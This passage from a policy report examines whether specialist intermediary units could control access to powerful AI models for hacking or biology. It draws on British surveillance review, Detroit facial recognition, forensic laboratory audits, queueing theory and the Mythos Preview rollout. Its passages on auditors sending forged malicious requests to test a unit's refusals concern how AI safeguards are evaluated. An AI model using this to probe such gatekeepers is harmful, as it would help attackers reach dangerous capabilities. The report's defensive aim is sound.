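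The result also applies only to novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from the same models because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. If that is right, the people best able to misuse the models include many who would pass a check on their qualifications. A university virologist who wants to do harm would gain more from an account than a beginner with the same intent, and could get one more easily. A specialist who asks what the work is for might notice that the request doesn't fit the virologist's project, which a check on credentials alone would almost certainly miss.

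## Whether specialist review catches bad requests and errors

The virologist's case depends on a specialist noticing when something is wrong with a request. The closest thing to a measurement of this comes from Britain, where police officers have long had to request telephone or internet records through a specialist unit.

The records, called communications data, show who contacted whom, when, where and how, but not the content of the messages. A detective who wants to know whose phone called a murder victim can't ask the phone company herself. She applies to her force's "single point of contact", which is often a team despite the name. Its members are trained for the job and hold an accreditation that phone companies can check. They make sure the request is lawful, the company can supply the data and the application contains no mistakes. In 2017, they passed the application to a "designated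 person", an official in the same organisation, who decided whether the request was necessary and whether its likely value justified the intrusion.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees British surveillance powers, reported that the units returned 33% of applications for more work that year and declined 0.83%. The designated persons returned 5% of the applications that reached them and rejected 1.71%.

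The units mostly improved requests. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights listed some of the units' reasons for refusing applications in 2016. Some applications were unclear, some didn't connect the phone number or email address to the crime, and some didn't justify the intrusion on other people whose data would be collected with the suspect's. A detective who has to explain why a number matters may discover that it doesn't, in which case a stranger's records stay private.

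The refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how strict a unit is. In 2016 the units declined 5% of applications and returned 27%. The refusal rate then fell about sixfold within a year, more likely because some units began returning applications they would once have declined than because detectives wrote much better ones.

These figures don't measure whether the approvals were right. To find out, someone would have to check the facts behind a sample of approved applications and count those that should have been declined. If ten in every 1,000 applications were improper, a unit that declined eight might have caught most of the improper ones, or none if the eight it declined were all proper. The figures also leave out detectives who never applied because they expected a refusal.

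Sending a request back with a note on what is missing works well when the requester is honest. A detective has a known employer and a supervisor, and the note helps her write a better request. An extortionist posing as the hospital could learn from the same note what to forge next. An AI unit could reasonably copy the British practice for requesters whose authority it has already confirmed, and refuse inadequate requests from everyone else without saying what is missing.

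### Independent approval since 2019

The designated persons worked for the organisations whose requests they judged. When they returned or rejected an application in 2016, 6% of the time it was because they didn't consider themselves independent of the investigation. That December, the EU's highest court ruled that access to stored communications data should normally need prior approval from a court or an independent body. In 2019 the UK set up a separate office for this, which merged with IPCO in March 2024. The single points of contact remain, so an ordinary request now goes through the police's own specialists and then to an outside official.

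The table gives the outside officials' decisions, from IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 226,383 | 329,098 |
| Decisions made | 223,322 | 320,539 |
| Authorised | 199,482 (89.3%) | 291,345 (90.9%) |
| Returned for more work | 23,596 (10.6%) | 29,129 (9.1%) |
| Rejected | 244 (0.11%) | 65 (0.02%) |

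The outside officials return nearly twice the share of applications that the designated persons did in 2017, and they reject only about one in 4,900. Another 8,558 applications were withdrawn in 2024. Some of these may effectively have been refusals, and in other cases the detective may no longer have needed the data.

The officials do question the substance of requests. About 30% of the reasons they gave for returning applications in 2024 concerned necessity or proportionality, and many of the rest concerned details such as dates. IPCO treats the number of returns as a sign of how closely its staff read each application. That is fair up to a point, since returning 29,000 applications shows that staff don't approve everything unread. But the officials work mainly from what the detective has written, so a clear application based on a false suspicion would be much more likely to pass than an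 honest but badly written one.

Refusals are also rare for hacking warrants. British agencies, including the police, need a warrant for "equipment interference", which includes breaking into phones and computers, and a current or former senior judge normally has to approve it. In 2024 these judges considered 3,036 applications for targeted warrants of this kind and refused eight. Across all the powers they review, they asked for clarification in 93 cases and approved most of those after the agency explained or revised its request. If an AI unit had a similar record, an outsider couldn't tell from the numbers whether its clients were careful or its reviewers were easily satisfied.

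### Mistakes by the reviewers

Errors are easier to count than bad approvals. IPCO recorded 1,730 cases in 2024 in which a mistake led to the disclosure of communications data (0.50% of authorisations). The specialists, known as single points of contact, caused 805 of them, more than the applicants (558) or the phone companies (360). The specialists got a date or time wrong in 349 cases, used the wrong phone number or other identifier in 226, and obtained data without authority in 207. Most errors overall were slips such as swapping two digits.

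The specialists may still have prevented far more errors than they made, because these figures leave out mistakes caught before any data was shared. But every person who copies a request can introduce a mistake. In the hospital's penetration test, one wrong digit in a network address could mean attacking a stranger's computer. The unit could avoid much of this risk by having software copy the addresses directly from the form the hospital signed.

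Some errors in Britain have affected members of the public. IPCO investigated nine potentially serious communications-data errors in 2024, in which police trying to help someone in danger went to the wrong address. It decided that none had caused significant harm. In 2025, four errors across all the powers IPCO oversees met the legal definition of serious, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

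Error counts also depend on how thoroughly people check. MI5, the domestic security service, reported 113 errors in its use of bulk personal datasets in 2024, up from 43 the year before. IPCO attributed the rise to stricter checks on the reasons staff gave for examining the data. A unit that reports no errors may therefore be doing excellent work or may not be checking. The count of communications-data errors covers wrong numbers and missing permissions, but not requests that an official approved through the correct procedure and shouldn't have believed.

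This checking has to keep up with demand. Applications rose by 45% between 2020 and 2024, and EconoTimes gives a total of 349,097 for 2025, but IPCO's budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4%, to £15.31 million. Sir Brian Leveson, the commissioner, warned that further cuts could force the office to inspect less often or less thoroughly, or to allow itself more time to answer applications, which would probably slow police investigations. Weaker inspections could harm the quality of review more than slower answers would, because inspectors recheck work that has already passed.

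The police can add to the pressure by marking too many applications as urgent, which requires an answer within six working hours. By April 2024 they were marking 25% this way. Inspectors found that some forces were misusing the grade, which made routine applications wait longer. After IPCO raised the matter with the police, the share fell to 18% by November. The inspectors could compare thousands of applications, but someone reading them one by one might have missed the misuse, because any single claim of urgency can look reasonable.

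Reviewers also can't easily catch a fault in a method everyone relies on. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrongly linked some innocent people to terrorism because an internet application worked in a way the agency's analysts didn't know about. Martin (2026) reported in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices, watchdog says* that this error led to five stops at ports or airports, in which officers detained people and copied the contents of their devices. IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. A second analyst trained in the same method would very likely have made the same mistake.

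### Detroit's facial recognition examiners

Facial recognition has a similar weakness. The software looks for the faces most like the suspect's, and if the suspect isn't in its database, any match it offers is wrong. In Detroit, as in New York, a specialist police unit runs searches for detectives. A Detroit detective sends a still image to the Crime Intelligence Unit, whose examiners compare it with police photographs and send back a possible name, called an investigative lead, or report that they found none. The unit is a specialist intermediary for an AI capability, though error is a greater danger here than theft.

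Detroit police bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. In 2019 the city's Board of Police Commissioners limited its use to violent crimes and home invasions. An analyst had to verify each match, a supervisor had to approve it, and detectives could treat it only as a lead, not as the sole basis for an arrest. The department says its policy requires "three independent sign offs" (Lengel, 2026, *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down*).

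Three people have sued the city after the software misidentified them, but only Porcha Woodruff's case clearly tests those rules. Robert Williams's arrest, over watches stolen from a shop, was based on a search that a state police examiner ran in March 2019, and police arrested Michael Oliver that July. The board did not approve its policy until September. Police arrested Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, when the sign-offs had been in force for more than three years. She was eight months pregnant, and prosecutors dropped the case the next month.

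The sign-offs failed to protect Woodruff partly because they all tested whether two faces looked alike. The examiners and the supervisor judged the resemblance first, then the detective put Woodruff's photograph in a line-up and the victim judged it again. Software that searches a large collection of photographs is good at finding an innocent person who resembles the suspect, so the same resemblance could easily mislead all of them. In Williams's case, the employee who picked out his photograph hadn't been in the shop during the theft. Phone records or an alibi would have been a much better check than asking another person to look at the same picture.

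Williams settled his case in June 2024. The terms, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), require the unit to refuse certain searches. Grounds for refusal include a crime that isn't on the permitted list, a poor image, a detective who hasn't taken the training, and no reasonable suspicion that the person pictured took part in the crime. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign each lead. The report must describe anything in the suspect's image that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face, and give the date of the matching photograph.

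The settlement also limits what detectives can do with a lead. They can't hold a line-up based on a lead alone, or make an arrest based only on a lead and a line-up. They need separate, reliable evidence. The police also agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which a lead preceded an arrest or a warrant, and the court can enforce the agreement for four years. The limits on using leads address the failure in Woodruff's case much more directly than requiring another signature would.

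Detectives have since almost stopped requesting searches. They submitted 115 requests in 2020. The department counted 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. It described the 2025 count as a 91% fall from 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department credits the rules it adopted under the settlement in August 2024, but those rules can't explain the whole fall. At the 2023 rate, detectives would have reached 28 searches by mid-April 2024, so they must have cut back well before August, perhaps because of the lawsuits.

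Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but they don't show that the examiners have become more accurate. The department has no figures on how often a search led to an arrest or conviction. It told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had completed the audit, but couldn't immediately supply a summary of the findings. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, welcomed the fall in searches but thinks the department shouldn't run any.

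An AI unit that tests hospital networks would face the same problem with how people use its results. A manager could read "no serious flaws found" as proof that the whole network is safe, when the unit had tested only the login server. The unit can state the test's limits in its report, as Detroit now does in its leads, but a warning works better when a rule enforces it. An insurer or regulator could refuse to accept the report as evidence about any system outside the agreed scope.

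### Testing the reviewers with known answers

The most direct ways to learn how often reviewers are right are to give them cases with known answers or to have outsiders redo their work. In 2008, Michigan's state police re-examined 200 firearms cases from the Detroit police laboratory. They found errors in about one in ten, and the city closed the laboratory.

A year later, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that Congress pay states and cities to remove public forensic laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors. Analysts who work for a police chief may feel pressure to produce the result detectives want, and their laboratory must compete with patrols for money. The report also called for research into bias and human error.

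In 2014 Houston moved its police laboratory into a separate organisation with its own board, the Houston Forensic Science Center. The centre's quality staff then began submitting made-up cases with known answers, disguised as ordinary police submissions. Analysts tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, so tests they don't recognise give a better picture of their daily work. Between 2015 and 2018 the staff submitted 973 such samples. The analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests.

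In a separate study of the centre's fingerprint section, examiners received 376 test prints in 144 made-up cases over about two and a half years and never matched a print to the wrong person. Other errors were more common. When the right person was in the database, a search put that person on the list of candidates only 41.7% of the time. Tests like these can show that a section seldom identifies the wrong person but often misses the right one, which a count of approvals and refusals would not reveal.

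An AI unit could test itself in the same way by having auditors send it forged requests, to see how many it approved, and genuine-looking requests from real hospitals, to see how many it wrongly refused. Researchers at MIT sent forged requests to DNA suppliers, with the poor results described earlier.

Proving that a unit is very good takes a lot of tests, however. Take the earlier target of stopping about 199 of every 200 malicious requests. If auditors send n forged requests and none gets through, they can be 95% confident that the true pass rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that it is below one in 200, they would therefore need about 600 forgeries in a row without a single success. (A unit that really let through one in 200 would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 600.)

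Houston's total suggests that a large laboratory can manage that many tests over a few years, although its samples covered several kinds of work. A small AI unit with a few hundred real jobs a year could not run that many unless it pooled results with other units. Even pooled results would apply only to the kinds of forgery the auditors had thought of. Far fewer tests would expose a bad unit, because one that let through half of all forgeries would almost certainly miss at least one of the first ten.

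### What one dishonest analyst can do

The case of Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston, shows how a dishonest analyst can defeat a second check. Dookhan reported results for samples she hadn't properly tested, and she admitted tampering with some samples so that a later test would agree with her results. She pleaded guilty in 2013, and in 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases. She had seemed to work several times as fast as her colleagues, which should have been a warning.

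The Colorado Bureau of Investigation concluded that Yvonne Woods, a DNA analyst with nearly 30 years' service, had deleted and altered data. It identified problems in more than 1,000 of her cases, though it didn't find that she had invented any DNA matches. Colleagues had raised concerns years earlier, and the laboratory had taken her off casework in 2018 but then let her return. The matter came to light in 2023 after an intern noticed missing data, and prosecutors charged Woods in January 2025.

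Independence from the police would not have been enough to prevent this. The Colorado laboratory belonged to a law enforcement agency, but the health department ran the one in Boston for most of Dookhan's time there. In both laboratories, the second check relied on samples or data that the dishonest analyst had already handled. An AI unit should therefore give the second reviewer the original request and the model's complete record, instead of a file that the first specialist put together. It should also have someone else repeat a random sample of finished jobs from the beginning.

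Concentrating the work makes this kind of misconduct more damaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 specialists share 6,000 jobs a year. Each leads 200, so one who cheats for nine years, about as long as Dookhan worked in Boston, spoils 1,800 jobs. Under vetted direct access, a hospital engineer who fakes her test results mainly harms her own hospital. The specialist's cheating should be easier to find, because a central unit has one set of records to search. But every client will want its job repeated at once.

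### When too few people can check

Colorado's intern found the gap because the data were available. Restricting a capability can prevent everyone outside the unit from making such checks. Biologists ran into this problem in 2013, when researchers at California's health department reported a new botulinum toxin, from a strain of bacteria that had infected an infant. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat patients with antitoxins that match the type. In tests on mice, none of the standard antitoxins against the seven known types neutralised the new one. The researchers called it an eighth type, H, and published their papers without its genetic sequence, which they intended to withhold until an effective antitoxin existed.

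Withholding the sequence made sense if the finding was right, because anyone who had it might have been able to make a poison for which hospitals had no treatment. But it also meant that other botulism experts couldn't use the papers to check what the toxin resembled.

In 2015 a team including scientists from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published new tests showing that the toxin was a hybrid, with parts resembling the known types A and F. Existing type A antitoxins, including those in products doctors already used, neutralised it completely. The main reason for keeping the sequence secret had therefore been mistaken, and the correction took more than a year and a half to appear in print.

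Secrecy didn't cause the original mistake, and it only partly explains why the correction took so long. Testing an antitoxin also requires the toxin, which few laboratories can handle safely. Publishing the sequence would still have helped, because the part resembling type A was a strong hint to try type A antitoxin again. The delay appears to have done little harm, but if the first tests had been right, publishing the sequence would have released dangerous information that nobody could take back. The researchers could have avoided most of the delay without that risk by giving the sequence and the strain to a second qualified laboratory at the start.

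An AI unit could likewise have another unit repeat the tests behind its most serious findings, using the full evidence. Outside firms did a similar check of Mythos Preview's open-source findings and often rated a flaw less serious than the model had. The hospital needs this kind of check more than most clients do. If the unit tells the hospital's engineer that the login server has a critical flaw but withholds the exploit, she can't easily tell whether the rating is right, and she may cut doctors off from patient records over a flaw that could have waited until the weekend.

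## What queues cost

A specialist who phones the hospital back, reads its request and has a colleague check the work can finish only so many jobs a week. If hospitals send more requests than that, some have to wait, and attackers can strike them in the meantime. Waits also become long well before the service reaches its limit, which planners can easily overlook.

### Why a nearly full unit is slow

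The simplest model of a queue gives the average time between sending a request and getting the result:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the average number of requests the unit could finish in a day if it always had work to do. Arrivals are the average number it receives in a day. The table applies the formula to a unit that can handle ten requests a day.

| Requests arriving per day | Share of time the unit is busy | Average time in the system | Average number of requests in hand |
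|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a day | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

Demand rises by less than a quarter from the first row to the last, but the average time rises twentyfold. This happens because requests come in bunches and some jobs take a long time. A unit with spare time soon catches up after a bunch, but one that is busy 99% of the time has almost no chance to. If 11 requests arrive each day, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by about one request a day for as long as that demand lasts.

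The model assumes that the unit handles one request at a time, that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most jobs are short and a few are long, and that nobody gives up waiting. Its result is a long-run average, which the queue would take years to reach at 9.9 arrivals a day. Real requests would probably bunch more than the model assumes, since news of a serious flaw would send many hospitals to the unit in the same week. But a unit that booked jobs in advance and kept them similar in length would have shorter waits than the formula predicts.

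A penetration test takes much longer than a tenth of a day, and the wait grows in proportion. If each test occupies the unit for a week, the hospital waits an average of five weeks for its report when the unit is 80% busy and 20 weeks when it is 95% busy. A hospital can plan an annual test around that delay, but it can't wait that long when an intruder is already in its network, so the unit needs an urgent lane.

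An urgent lane works well if few people use it. Suppose 9.5 requests a day arrive and one in ten goes to the front of the queue. The urgent requests then take about a fifth of a day on average, and the others take 2.2 days instead of two. If half the requests are urgent, the rest take 3.7 days, and if everyone claims urgency, the average returns to two days. Somebody therefore has to check claims of urgency, as British inspectors did when police forces marked too many data requests as urgent.

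Spare capacity shortens the wait for everyone. If the same unit could handle 11 requests a day instead of 10, the average time would fall from two days to two-thirds of a day. Its staff would then be idle about 14% of the time, which a finance department may see as waste. The warning from Britain's surveillance commissioner that budget cuts could slow his office's answers fits this arithmetic, because a small cut to a busy office can add a lot to the wait.

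Splitting requests among separate units makes the wait longer. If five units can each handle ten requests a day and each receives 9.5, a request takes an average of two days to complete. If the units shared one queue and any of them could take the next request, the average would fall to a little under half a day.

### Backlogs in forensic laboratories

American crime laboratories have had long queues for years. *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023), a census by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, reports a backlog of 710,900 requests at the end of 2020, counting those not completed within 30 days. That was more than 11 weeks' work at that year's pace. The backlog had been 895,500 in 2009 and 570,100 in 2014. It grew after 2014 even though the laboratories received 12% fewer requests in 2020, partly because some had suspended work during the pandemic. The laboratories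 also had about 1,500 vacancies, compared with 15,600 filled full-time posts.

Backlogs differ widely between kinds of work. Laboratories received about 225,000 requests for firearms analysis in 2020 and completed 199,000, and the firearms backlog had nearly doubled since 2014. By contrast, the backlog of DNA samples from arrested and convicted people, which laboratories process for databases, fell from 502,500 in 2009 to 64,800 in 2014. Laboratories can process these samples in large batches, which suggests that a unit could keep up with routine scans much more easily than with unusual jobs.

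*Project FORESIGHT Annual Report, 2024-2025* (Speaker, 2026) gives more recent figures from a benchmarking programme at West Virginia University. The median laboratory took 125 days from receiving the first item of evidence to reporting on DNA casework, 104 days for firearms and 50 for digital evidence. A quarter of the laboratories took 249 days or more for DNA. Some of that time passes because police send further items later. Counted from the last item, the medians were 67 days for DNA, 34 for firearms and 54 for digital evidence, but the samples differ because many laboratories record only one of the two measures.

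FORESIGHT also tracks the same laboratories from year to year. The table gives their average annual changes between the financial years 2018 and 2025.

| Kind of work | Cases submitted | Cases completed per employee | Number of employees | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA casework | +13.9% | +7.6% | +5.5% | +9.6% |
| Drugs | +14.0% | +12.6% | +0.9% | +15.1% |
| Firearms | +20.6% | +21.5% | −1.6% | +13.4% |
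| Fingerprints | −4.0% | +0.2% | −3.1% | +14.5% |

The first two columns are simple averages of yearly changes, which tend to exaggerate growth when the numbers vary widely, and the last two are compound rates. The columns therefore don't combine exactly, but they still show that waits grew even though employees in all four fields completed more cases each. A rise of 9.6% a year nearly doubles the time to report over seven years. Fingerprint sections received fewer cases, but they also lost staff, and their waits more than doubled.

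Very small laboratories also cost more per case. Speaker estimates that an efficient laboratory handling 100 digital evidence cases a year spends about $3,900 on each, while one handling 1,000 spends about $1,200. An AI unit would have different costs, but even with few clients it would need secure machines, trained reviewers and auditors. This favours a few fairly large units over many small ones, and gives managers a reason to keep those units nearly full.

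In Britain, police forces usually send seized phones and computers to their own digital forensic units. When HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, inspected these units in 2022, it found more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination, not counting some already in the system. It described some delays as "so egregious that victims were being failed". Its accompanying press release said some forces were overwhelmed and had no clear understanding of what digital forensics is. A summary by Norfolk's elected police commissioner said that in many forces a few specialists were trying to manage an overburdened system.

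In February 2026, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* (2026) put the digital forensics backlog at more than 20,000 devices. ITV News' *'Reporting the case is my biggest regret'* (2026) described the number as nearly constant since 2019. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog*, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, told the committee that the government didn't know how many delays there were.

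Even a constant backlog could mean that people have adjusted to a bad service. The queue stays level only if the units examine devices as fast as they arrive or if some requests disappear, perhaps because detectives send fewer devices or because a victim withdraws and the case closes. An AI unit should therefore count the requests still waiting, record cancelled ones, and ask former clients why they stopped applying.

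Small public units would find it hard to shorten queues by hiring more specialists, because they struggle to keep the ones they have. Computer Weekly found from freedom of information requests that around half of police digital forensic units had vacancies. Hertfordshire's unit had 11 vacancies and 23 full-time staff. Private cybersecurity firms paid three or four times as much. A unit that runs exploit-writing models would need people with similar skills, and would compete for them with the same firms and with AI developers.

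### When everything depends on one laboratory

A central unit can cause delays through its own errors as well as through too much demand. In early 2020 most of the United States depended on a single COVID-19 test, designed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 4 February, and the CDC sent kits to state and local public health laboratories. Many of them found that one component gave a positive signal in samples that contained no virus. Most of these laboratories then had to send patients' samples to the CDC in Atlanta, which added days to each result.

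Other laboratories had the skill to make their own tests, but the emergency rules required FDA authorisation before they could use them on patients. On 26 February the FDA let laboratories use the CDC kit without the faulty component, and three days later it allowed qualified laboratories to start using their own tests while it reviewed those tests. By then South Korea, which had authorised a private company's test in early February, had tested tens of thousands of people. Later investigations pointed to contamination of the American kits at the CDC, and the agency's scientists also found a flaw in the component's design.

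The rules had a sensible purpose, since a bad test can send an infected person home. But they made the country's testing depend on one laboratory getting its first attempt right. Similarly, if a faulty update or a break-in forced a specialist AI unit to stop work, every client would lose the capability at once. A second unit with its own machines and staff would be the best protection. The authorities would also need to decide beforehand when to let other vetted organisations do the work themselves, because three weeks is a long time to spend deciding that during an emergency.

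The FBI had a different problem after two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. Its digital forensic specialists couldn't open a locked iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The FBI already had other people who could help, but nobody asked them for two months. On 16 February 2016 the government obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock the phone. Apple refused, and the dispute became a national argument about encryption.

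The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the episode in a March 2018 report. The FBI's Remote Operations Unit, which developed ways to get into devices mainly for national security work, was in the same division as the forensic specialists. Its chief did not learn that the specialists needed help until a meeting shortly before the government went to court. The chief then contacted outside suppliers and found one that had almost finished a technique for opening the phone. The supplier demonstrated it in March 2016, and the government dropped its case against Apple.

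The inspector general found no evidence that FBI leaders had lied about what the bureau could do, but concluded that the specialists had not pursued every possibility before the government went to court. Some staff believed that techniques developed for national security were off limits in criminal cases. Extra capacity would not have helped, because the right people didn't know about the request. If several AI units each guard their own methods, a hospital's request could get stuck in the same way. A simple remedy would be to send all the units any job that has made no progress after a fixed number of days.

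### What restrictions did to anthrax and Ebola research

Restrictions can also slow work that never enters a queue, and waiting times don't measure that delay. After the anthrax letters, Congress tightened access to dangerous pathogens through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a bioterrorism law of 2002. Many scientists feared that the paperwork and background checks would drive people out of the field.

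Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. They analysed papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, and used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not restrict, for comparison. They counted papers, authors and newcomers to the field, traced which institutions published together, and compared the number of papers with the research money awarded.

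After 2002, the field produced more papers, had more authors, and saw more collaboration between institutions. Research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, although some had expected it to. However, author turnover rose in anthrax and Ebola research, a change not found in *Klebsiella* research. Each paper also cost roughly two to five times as much as before.

The restrictions are unlikely to explain the whole increase, because government spending on biodefence rose steeply in the same years, and a sudden rise in funding usually produces fewer papers per dollar. Some of the money pays for buildings and training, and some for vaccine development, which may produce few publications. The study measured the overall change but couldn't separate these causes. The result is still a warning that restrictions can make research much more expensive while the number of papers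 keeps rising.

These scientists had vetted direct access. Much of the burden came from registration, security and training, and after that they could carry on with their experiments. Under a specialist intermediary, a scientist would have to wait for each experiment that needed the restricted capability. A virologist who needs 30 answers, each depending on the last, would wait 60 days if answers took an average of two days each.

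### Waiting for Mythos

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the US government's main civilian cyber defence agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had no access to Anthropic's restricted AI model, Mythos Preview. More than 40 organisations had access, and the National Security Agency was already using the model. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what it could do. It was unclear whether turmoil at CISA had contributed to the delay.

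CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, about nine weeks after Project Glasswing launched, but still lacked clear guidance from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. A month later, *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that a CISA team was using Mythos to look for flaws in federal code.

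Officials had also discussed giving CISA a role much like that of a specialist intermediary. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) described a proposal for the agency to scan other federal agencies' networks with the model. Meanwhile, technology chiefs at those agencies were frustrated by how little the White House had told them, and some turned to industry contacts for information. If those agencies had all depended on CISA for the capability, they would also have shared its nine-week wait.

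CISA would have taken on this work with far fewer people. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and that the president's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs. The acting director had told employees that the agency also planned to hire. By the queue formula, a unit that was 80% busy before losing a third of its capacity would receive work faster than it could finish it.

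Nine weeks is a long delay when developers release new models so often. According to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026), the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A presidential order of 2 June asked developers to give the government voluntary access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A full 30-day review would use about 60% of the median gap. If a specialist unit then spent another month testing the model and training its staff, its clients could always be at least one model behind.

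Applicants for verified access have waited too, often for a programme to open. Anthropic's first partners began using Mythos Preview in April, but the company didn't merge Glasswing into a verification programme with a tier for individual defenders until October. Scientists fared worse, since Mythos 5 came out in June and in September Anthropic still expected to open its biology programme to more of them "soon". An approved user can normally start work whenever she likes, so waiting a month once for verification matters less than waiting a month for every job. Developers could make the comparison much easier by publishing how long applicants wait for a decision, including the slowest tenth.

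### Flaws arriving faster than repairs

Finding a flaw quickly is of limited use if nobody has time to fix it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and counted 97 as patched, according to the open-source security site Openwall (2026). By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The number of reported flaws without a known patch had risen from 1,499 to 4,458. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day on average, while about three a day were patched.

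The comparison is rough. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed many duplicates from the November total, so the earlier count probably includes duplicates too. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and maintainers have had less time to act on recent reports. But these problems are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference between reports and repairs.

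In May, some of the volunteers and companies that maintain the software asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. That average is likely to be too low because it leaves out the slowest repairs, which weren't finished yet.

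Before a flaw reaches a maintainer, it may have waited in two other queues, one for outside review and one for report writing. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports on the confirmed findings. Some of the other confirmed findings were duplicates or already known to maintainers, and some were waiting because the people who write the reports had no time. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review.

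A slow specialist unit may therefore do very little harm in this kind of work. If maintainers can fix three flaws a day, they gain nothing from receiving 21 instead of ten, unless the extra reports help them choose the worst ones to fix. Reporting flaws faster than maintainers can fix them also puts details of unfixed flaws in more inboxes. Where repairs are the slowest step, a unit should spend its time ranking flaws and helping to write patches.

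The argument doesn't apply to organisations that can repair their own systems. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its customers used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of reporting flaws to volunteers. A two-month wait for a scan would leave these companies with flaws for two more months that they could have fixed in days. The hospital can fix only some of its systems itself. Its engineer can change a bad setting on the login server the same afternoon, but has to wait for the manufacturer to fix an infusion pump.

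### Whether AI can shorten the queue

The same models could help a specialist unit process requests faster. An AI system could check that a form is complete, compare the requested addresses with public records and draft a summary for the specialist. If this cut the time spent handling each request by a quarter, a unit that could handle ten a day could handle 13.3. With 9.5 requests arriving a day, the unit was nearly full before, so even this modest help would cut the average time from arrival to completion from two days to about a quarter of a day.

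The gain lasts only if demand does not rise. If the shorter wait attracts another 3.3 requests a day, the average wait returns to two days. That is an increase of about 35%, less than the 45% rise in British applications for communications data between 2020 and 2024. The same thing happened at the FORESIGHT laboratories, where waits grew even though each employee completed more cases. AI also makes requests easier to write. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers were facing a deluge of poor AI-generated bug reports, and a unit with an online form would probably receive many poor AI-generated requests too.

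How much checking a unit can safely leave to AI depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic as real. At that rate, a maintainer who agrees to receive unchecked findings would waste some time on roughly one report in 17, which may be acceptable if the others arrive sooner. But a unit that wrongly approved one malicious request in 17 would give attackers a great deal of help. The Lords committee was similarly cautious about forensic work, where it thought current AI models struggled to meet criminal justice standards.

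Some checks don't require judgement, however. Software can confirm within seconds that the hospital's technicians have placed the unit's code on the right server, and it stays reliable as the number of clients grows. A unit could automate these checks and let a returning client repeat last year's test under the same authorisation, with the specialist reading only what has changed. Specialists would then have more time for new clients and unusual requests, where forgery is most likely.

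AI can speed up patching in a similar way, since models can already propose patches. But a maintainer still has to read each one, because a bad patch can break the software for everyone who uses it or open a new flaw. If AI doubles the number of proposed patches and the maintainer still has only two evenings a week to read them, the delay moves from writing patches to reviewing them.

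## How people get around the unit

A requester whom the unit has refused or kept waiting for weeks may look for another way to get the work done. Many such people are honest but have a job to finish, and somebody they know may be able to do it the same afternoon. Several cases from American policing show how this happens, because some police agencies there have used facial recognition under tight rules and others under loose ones.

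### The New York fire marshal

Like Detroit's examiners, the Facial Identification Section of the New York Police Department (NYPD) runs face searches for detectives. It compares each picture with a collection of arrest and parole photographs. Department policy forbids comparing the picture with any other photographs unless a very senior official approves it for that case.

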